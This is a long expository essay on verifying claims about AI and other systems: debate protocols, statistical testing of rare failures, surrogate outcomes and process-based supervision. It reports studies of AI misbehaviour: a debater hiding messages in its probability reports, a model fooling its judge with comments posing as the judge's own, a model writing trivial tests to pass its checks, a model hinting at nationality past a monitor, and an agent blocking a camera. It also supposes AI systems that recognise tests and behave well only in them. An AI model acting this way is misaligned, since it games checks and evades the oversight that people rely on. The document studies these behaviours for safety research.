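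The black-box assumption is the most promising one to relax. A language model trained on a vast number of human judgments can predict many new ones. If a challenger predicts the lawyer's opinions well, it can name the ruinous clause, and one question to the lawyer is enough to confirm it. The lower bound does not rule this out, because it applies only to protocols that must work for every possible judge. But a protocol that relies on such predictions can miss flaws that the challenger fails to predict.

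### What a debate can convey besides its verdict

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. If it is, the proponent can win honestly while choosing evidence that also leads the judge to believe neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause, and nobody argued against that explanation.

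One version of doubly-efficient debate handles computations that involve chance. At each step, the proponent reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the challenger objects if the report is too far from its own estimate. A proponent can hide a message in these reports by shifting each one slightly up or down, depending on the message. If the shifts are small enough, the proponent's chance of winning hardly changes.

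Holland and colleagues prove that the information disclosed by these shifts grows at least in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift, until the whole message is disclosed. In the most favourable case for the proponent, their theorem allows shifts of up to 1/2,400 with little effect on its chance of winning. For shifts of that size, the formula gives an estimate of several million steps to disclose a one-bit message. The proven leak is therefore slow, but a persuasive debater working in ordinary language has many other ways to influence a judge.

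A partial remedy lets the challenger also object to the average shift over many steps. An honest proponent with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a proponent that keeps shifting its reports by a detectable amount wins with probability at most 1/150. Averaging over 10,000 steps makes a shift of 1/15,000 detectable in the same case. The remedy requires more work from the verifier and addresses only this way of hiding a message.

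### Experiments with human judges

The OpenAI team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Its early, unstructured debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Between 2022 and 2024, other groups tested debates about passages of text. Debate helped when the judge couldn't read the passage but the debaters could read it and quote from it. It helped less, or not at all, when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

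Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

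Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy in that condition did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group improved by 16 points but finished only about nine points ahead, because it had started ten points lower.

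Individual judges were correct 43.1 percent of the time, and majority votes were correct 62.5 percent of the time. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by how confident people were, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments reached that level.

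Despite these gains, accuracy remains far below what a protocol with a soundness guarantee would provide. Guessing would be right half the time, and even the weighted votes were wrong in about a third of cases. Repeating the debate might not help, because people may make the same mistake every time.

### Experiments with model judges

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though not by a statistically significant amount. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Panels of judges did not solve the problem. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority (25.8 versus 17.7 percent in panels of three).

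In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 abstract visual puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

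Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

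Debate is meant as a training method, however, and a debater can learn during training to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

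Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that posed as the judge's own. It did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and stayed there for many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

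Giving the model an extra turn to answer the critic helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With that judge, critics often invented quotations or errors. Even with the normal judge, critics without a word limit learned to win almost every debate with long-winded objections. Limiting them to 150 words prevented this but left them less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

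When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained to do so directly. They suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or given feedback that was too noisy. They also describe an independent 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics. Accuracy improved, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

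Both groups could detect when a judge was being fooled because every mathematics problem had a known answer. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested whether debate training works on tasks without known answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

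## What trials can certify about rare failures

The protocols described so far check claims against evidence that already exists, such as a computation or a judge's opinions. How often a driverless car will injure someone depends on the world, so two AI systems cannot settle it by arguing. Herman and Rothblum (2024), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, note that a verifier cannot check a statistical claim without its own access to the source of the data. A dishonest prover can describe a dangerous system in exactly the words an honest prover would use for a safe one. Only observations can tell the two systems apart, and many observations are needed if failures are rare.

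### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

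Certifying with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The same calculation applies to random checks of an oracle's answers. If one answer in a million is false, finding a false one with 95 percent probability also takes about three million checks.

One failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same certificate then requires 4.7 million trials. Even a system with a true rate of one failure in ten million has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in three million trials and missing the certificate through bad luck.

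The 95 percent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass the test only one time in twenty. The probability that a system is safe, given that it passed, also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing 3 by this rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so claims about injury rates need far fewer miles.

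| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20 percent of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

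The last row allows a 20 percent chance of missing the improvement. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect, but for deaths the minimum is 275 million, because even a record with no deaths has to be that long.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published data on 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It reports about 182 crashes with injuries, 82 percent fewer than the 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers. Luck cannot explain these gaps. For a count of three, the 95 percent upper bound is about eight, far below 58.

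Smaller samples support much weaker conclusions. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo reports as a 100 percent reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have none about 15 percent of the time.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles. Only about three of Waymo's crashes involved a serious injury or a death, so at most about three were fatal. Waymo's death rate could therefore be far below the human rate or close to it. The national rate is an imperfect standard because it includes motorways and motorcycles. Showing that a fleet matches that rate takes 275 million miles if no one dies, and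 about 435 million if one person does.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it covers only crashes that human drivers have had, and a driverless car might cause new kinds.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. But the comparison took a lot of judgment, because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS examined 736 automated crashes and estimated that people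 would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Life-critical software

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

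Programmers also repair faults as they find them, which lowers the failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure rate per input fell from about one in ten after two repairs to less than one in a thousand after six. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 repairs, but the later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

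Testing takes much less time for systems that act seldom and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. AI systems that work with text can also be tested quickly, because a company can run millions of test conversations in parallel. But somebody still has to recognise the failures, and at one minute per conversation, reviewing three million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

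Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is always practical.

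### When past trials stop counting

The rule of three applies only if the system in use is the one that was tested. Strictly, every software update resets the count to zero. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics. If the miles were split equally among ten releases, each would have about 27 million. Zero deaths over that distance would rule out only death rates above 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate in 2013.

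The combined figures show the service's average performance. Applying them to the next release requires assuming that the update makes nothing worse, and Waymo evaluates each release separately before using it. An earlier Waymo analysis (2026), covering 220 million miles up to March, also found 82 percent fewer injury crashes, so updates do not seem to have harmed the overall injury record. But an update could add a rare and deadly fault without visibly changing that figure.

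The conditions of a trial limit what it can certify, just as the version tested does. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places with little snow, so it provides almost no evidence about icy motorways. If one use in a thousand is of a kind that the trials never included, the system might fail in every such use, so even three million trials without a failure can't rule out an overall failure rate of one in a thousand. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs on which the system fails instead of drawing inputs at random.

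An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. A system that misbehaves in one of every thousand real uses, but recognises 99.9 percent of tests and behaves well in those, would fail only one test in a million. A tester who knew what share of tests the system recognised could correct for this, but that share is hard to measure. If the system recognises every test, even a long clean record provides no evidence about real use. Trials in real use avoid this problem only if the system does not recognise when someone is watching.

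### How many samples a prover can save

A company usually knows far more about its system than an outside verifier does. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of how much a prover with such knowledge can reduce the number of observations the verifier needs. In the paper's model, the verifier draws random samples from an unknown distribution over N possible values, and the prover knows the whole distribution. The verifier must accept if the distribution has the claimed property and reject if it is far from having it.

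A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. Suppose a distribution has a million possible values, and a prover claims that at most half of them ever occur. Without a prover, checking this takes on the order of N/log N samples, where N is the number of possible values. But the prover can list the values that occur, and the verifier can check whether its own samples are on the list. If every list of half a million values omits values with a total probability of at least 5 percent, 60 samples expose the false claim with 95 percent probability.

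The list in this example has up to half a million entries. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, found interactive protocols that avoid such long messages for several basic quantities, including the number of values that occur. The verifier needs roughly √N samples, or about 1,000 for a million values, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 2024 they extended this to every property decidable in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution, provided the prover cannot break a hash function.

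Some properties cannot be verified with fewer than about √N samples. One is uniformity, where all N values are equally likely. Samples from a uniform distribution look just like samples from one that uses only a random half of the values, until some value comes up twice. With a million values, it takes about 1,200 samples to have an even chance of a repeat. A prover does not help, because only one distribution is uniform, so the verifier could work out for itself everything an honest prover would send. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) points out that several provers who all know the same distribution do not help either.

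The same argument applies to rare failures, where the only outcomes that matter are success and failure. If a system fails once in a million trials, its prover can send the same messages an honest prover would send for a system that never fails, so the verifier can detect the difference only if its own samples include a failure. A protocol that always accepts a perfect system and accepts this one at most 5 percent of the time therefore needs about three million samples, whatever the prover sends.

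The opposite claim can be much easier to check. Canonne and colleagues prove that a verifier can confirm that a distribution is far from uniform with a fixed number of samples, however large N is. In one protocol, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a real sample or a value chosen uniformly at random. A prover who knows the distribution can guess which it received more often than chance if the distribution is far from uniform, but not if it is uniform. Proving that a system is unsafe can be easier still, because one failure that the verifier can reproduce is enough.

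### Assumptions that replace trials

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this can reduce the number of trials they need. Suppose a careful design review leaves a 90 percent probability that a system never fails and a 10 percent probability that it fails once in a million uses. By Bayes' rule, about 750,000 trials without a failure reduce the probability of the faulty version to 5 percent. If the two versions were equally likely at the start, it would take about 2.9 million. This reduction comes entirely from the review, so it depends on the 90 percent estimate being accurate.

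Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers who can draw samples from a chosen part of a distribution. A tester who runs 30,000 clean trials in the most dangerous 1 percent of a system's uses can certify an overall failure rate below one in a million, provided the tester is right that the other 99 percent are safe.

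Adding a monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed to certify a low rate of harm, provided that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the system's. Suppose an AI system attempts something harmful in at most one use in a thousand, and a monitor misses at most one attempt in a thousand. With independent mistakes, about 3,000 clean trials of each could certify a combined rate of at most one in a million. But if the monitor misses exactly the kind of harm that the system attempts, the combined rate can be as high as one in a thousand.

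Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Short trials cannot establish independence either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But even if they failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

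One remedy is to add a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If the main system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and engineers put the probability of any fault in the backup at 1 percent, the probability that both fail in a given use is at most one in a million. Supporting the main system's failure rate takes only about 30,000 trials without a failure, but the 1 percent is the engineers' judgment, which those trials do not test.

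A proof about code, like the one for the $100 payment limit, removes the need for trials, but only for the part of the system it covers.

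## Actions whose consequences come late or cannot be undone

Trials can certify a system that acts millions of times under similar conditions, but many important actions happen only once. When a government reforms its pensions, a company builds a factory, or a developer releases a new kind of AI system, the evidence on whether the decision was wise comes afterward.

Delay, a missing counterfactual and irreversibility can each make an action hard to verify, and each can occur without the others. A retirement plan takes decades to succeed or fail, though the saver can change it at any time. The effects of a rise in interest rates appear within a year or two, and the central bank can reverse the rise, but nobody can observe the same economy without it. Pulling out a tooth is irreversible, though the patient soon knows whether the pain has gone.

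### Surrogates and Prentice's condition

The usual answer to delay is a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on a condition for valid surrogates that Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Among people with the same surrogate value and the same background characteristics, the outcome must be statistically independent of the treatment. Leaving out the background characteristics, the condition is

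P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Once someone knows S, learning whether the patient received the treatment must not change the prediction of Y.

Suppose that, with or without a certain drug, 80 percent of patients whose tumours shrink survive for five years, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The drug raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 30 to 60 percent. Researchers can then calculate, without waiting five years, that the drug raises five-year survival from 52 to 64 percent.

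Now suppose the drug also damages the heart, which lowers survival by 15 percentage points in both groups. Tumours still shrink twice as often, but survival among treated patients is 49 percent, lower than without the drug. Prentice's condition fails because the heart damage affects survival independently of the tumour.

To test the condition directly, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. For a new treatment, they must wait for the outcome that the surrogate was meant to replace.

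### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats can turn into a fatal arrhythmia, so it was reasonable to expect that suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

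The trial's encainide and flecainide arms were stopped early because too many patients were dying. The table shows total deaths after an average of ten months, from Journal Watch (1991), alongside deaths from arrhythmia.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3 percent) | 26 (3.5 percent) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

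The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reports similar findings for moricizine. Deaths may have risen because the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which makes it easier for a signal to circle back and set off an arrhythmia.

A surrogate can even hide the harm, as it did in a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how researchers gave the drug to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the researchers concluded that the drug treated arrhythmia effectively. By then nine lorcainide patients and one placebo patient had died, so the sixth-week heart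 recordings could not include them.

### A surrogate index for job training

Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome. They tested it on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its extra services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

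To see whether early data could have revealed this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results. Using data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they built a formula that predicted employment over the full nine years from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They applied it to the early data from Riverside's two groups and compared the predictions. The table shows the estimated effect in percentage points.

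| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect. The raw early effect was almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index's estimate for earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter against a true effect of $249.

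This success depends on both Prentice's condition and comparability, the assumption that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both places. Athey and colleagues found a small but statistically significant violation of comparability. They also calculated that, without Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data would only narrow the effect on employment to between −18.6 and +12.4 points, leaving it unclear whether the programme helped or harmed.

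No one could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results. Evaluators of a new job-training programme could then rely on the record of earlier programmes, but a new kind of action would have no such record.

### How often surrogates mislead

Large online platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting only a few weeks, so they have more experience with surrogates than almost anyone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change seldom helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. The size of an effect is less stable. In one advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, effects after a year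 could be more than double those at two months.

A high rate of agreement between early and late results can also overstate how well the early results predict the late ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that a surrogate index at Netflix agreed with the two-month result about 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79 percent had a significant benefit at two months, and the index found 65 percent of all the changes with such a benefit. If the 95 percent refers to decisions to launch a change, as Sigerson and colleagues describe it, these figures imply that only about one change in ten was worth launching, so launching nothing would have been the right decision about 90 percent of the time.

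Sigerson and colleagues also describe several cases in which an effect later reversed. In one, Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes can produce such errors even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and are likely to still be using it next year. A formula fitted to their behaviour to predict next year's use from this week's will overestimate the benefit of a change that gets busy people to click more this week, because the change does not give them more free time.

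### Optimizing against a surrogate

A surrogate becomes less reliable when people choose actions for their effect on it. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 possible plans affect a surrogate only by improving the real outcome, while the other ten raise the surrogate and do nothing else. A plan chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of being one of those ten. But if the ten also have the highest surrogate scores, anyone who picks the top-scoring plan will get a useless one, even though the surrogate is a good guide to most of the plans. A more thorough search makes this mistake more likely because it is more likely to include one of the ten.

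An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a team whose past experiments might show that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day activity will rise, but it will no longer predict 60-day activity as it did before.

Better surrogates reduce the problem. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of targeting customers to maximise revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues cite research in which a policy based on a surrogate index did about as well as one based on the true long-term outcome, though the comparison had little statistical power.

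If a verifier scores plans by an early measurement as a surrogate for the later outcome, even an honest AI system can end up proposing a plan that scores well because of the measurement's flaws. This is far more likely when an AI system searches through many plans than when a team tests a few ideas.

### The missing counterfactual and long-range forecasts

The studies of heart drugs and job training could measure an effect because they had control groups. Without the placebo group, 63 deaths among 755 heart patients might have looked like the normal course of the disease. A national pension reform or a treaty has no control group, so waiting longer would not make its effect measurable in this way.

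The alternative is to ask experts what will happen. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether borders would change.

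Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every country the average frequency of the event. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies that nobody knew in advance.

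| Topic and horizon | Simple rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons a 72 percent probability of doing so, and gave the others 9 percent. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts of border changes, and at 25 years the forecasters only narrowly beat the simple rule. Experts gave an average probability of 37 percent to the border changes that happened.

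These results show that some long-range forecasts contain real information, but they probably overstate how much a verifier could expect from such forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, and the study included just 15 nuclear experts. Larger samples are hard to assemble because, as Open Philanthropy notes, many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

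Evaluating an action is harder still, because it takes two forecasts, one of what happens if people take the action and one of what happens if they don't, and only one of them can be scored. When the event is rare, even that score is little help in judging the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent a year or almost zero. At 5 percent a year, the world would still have had a 28 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

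### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Sometimes trying an action would show whether it works, but the trial could do unacceptable harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Griffin for colleagues at AISI, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but if it is poisonous, the patients may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a person would. Driverless cars present the same trade-off because the most direct evidence about fatal crashes comes from public roads.

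The trade-off is mild for some work. A document about company culture is hard to judge by reading it, but a company can adopt it and see what happens to its profits. If the document is bad, the company loses some money and can replace it. Griffin argues that much commercial work and research on making AI more capable has this kind of feedback, even if the resulting AI systems are dangerous.

A task is unsafe to verify when every direct test is dangerous. Griffin's main example is research on aligning superintelligent AI, where the direct test is to build the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Only the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent would then show that a claim of safety was false.

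Doctors can learn from irreversible harm because a trial exposes relatively few people. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide would have died, but about 37 more than that did. The trial's results led doctors to avoid flecainide in patients with damaged hearts, which protected later patients. If an action affects everyone at once and cannot be undone, what people learn from it comes too late to protect anyone.

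### Judging a plan before it runs

A verifier can also judge the plan instead of the outcome. In process-based supervision, an AI system receives feedback on each step of its work, whereas outcome-based supervision rewards it for the final result. Feedback on a step can come before anyone takes the step, which avoids the delay and danger of waiting for the outcome.

If training adds up the rewards over a whole task, the system can learn to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to get, even if it gets feedback on each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that removes the incentive for it.

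Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the current reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA chooses the action at step i to maximise only

r(i) + A(i)

where r(i) is the immediate reward and A(i) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The system can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's foresight. An early step that secretly sets up a later reward gains nothing, unless the overseer also thinks it is a good step.

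Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

- **Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA it earned lower rewards and wrote better code.
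- **Loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor did not notice. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
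- **A simulated grid.** An agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one block and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that hinted at nationality led the copy to better-scoring decisions. Approval must therefore depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what the step leads to. This is again Griffin's trade-off, in which feedback that follows the real outcome more closely allows better performance but also rewards strategies the overseer does not understand.

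MONA also excludes good strategies of that kind. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced this move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

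MONA also does not correct the overseer's own mistakes. A single step can still look good but be bad, as when the programming model writes code that simply returns the expected answer to each test. The system still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is better than it is. A plan can also fail even if everyone involved is honest. A panel of cardiologists in the 1980s would probably have approved the plan to suppress extra heartbeats, because the reasoning was plausible and only the deaths showed that it was wrong.

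### Splitting a project into steps

People can get early evidence about many long projects by dividing them into steps and checking each one. Bridge builders survey the ground before they pour the foundations, test the concrete before they build on it, and load the finished deck before they let traffic across. Engineers know from theory and from thousands of older bridges how each result relates to the bridge's later safety. An AI that proposes a bridge can therefore provide most of the relevant evidence long before the bridge is old.

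Early checks are less useful when nobody knows how they relate to the final result. The heart drugs had passed an early check because they suppressed the extra beats. Dividing a project into more steps does not help if every check relies on an untested surrogate. Errors in the checks also add up. If each of 20 independent checks is right 99 percent of the time, at least one will be wrong in about 18 percent of projects.

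Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In the loan experiment, the summary contained no forbidden word and the decision followed from the summary, so a reviewer who checked each step alone would have found nothing wrong. Detecting the problem required comparing complete runs that differed only in the applicant's nationality.

Finally, some steps are too large to check and impossible to divide. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size that could do unacceptable damage by itself, but warn that this may severely restrict very capable systems. Publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is one such indivisible step. The developer can test the model for months and give a few users access first, but once strangers have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back, whatever it discovers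 later.

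## Judgments with no ground truth to check against

Many judgments have no usable ground truth, that is, no correct answer that is fixed independently of the judges and can be used to score their verdicts. If the evidence in a criminal case is lost, nobody may ever learn whether the defendant was guilty, and no experiment can show that one poem is better than another. By contrast, a developer who publishes a model's weights may later learn whether it was a mistake. Without ground truth, nobody can measure how often a verifier accepts false claims.

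### Four reasons why the answer is missing

Sometimes a truth exists but stays hidden. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, even if all the evidence has gone.

Sometimes the question is underspecified. If someone asks an AI for the best summary of a document without saying who will read it, the right answer may depend on whether the reader is an engineer or a minister.

Other answers depend on whose values count. City residents may agree on every fact about rents and open space and still disagree about whether to use a plot of land for flats or a park.

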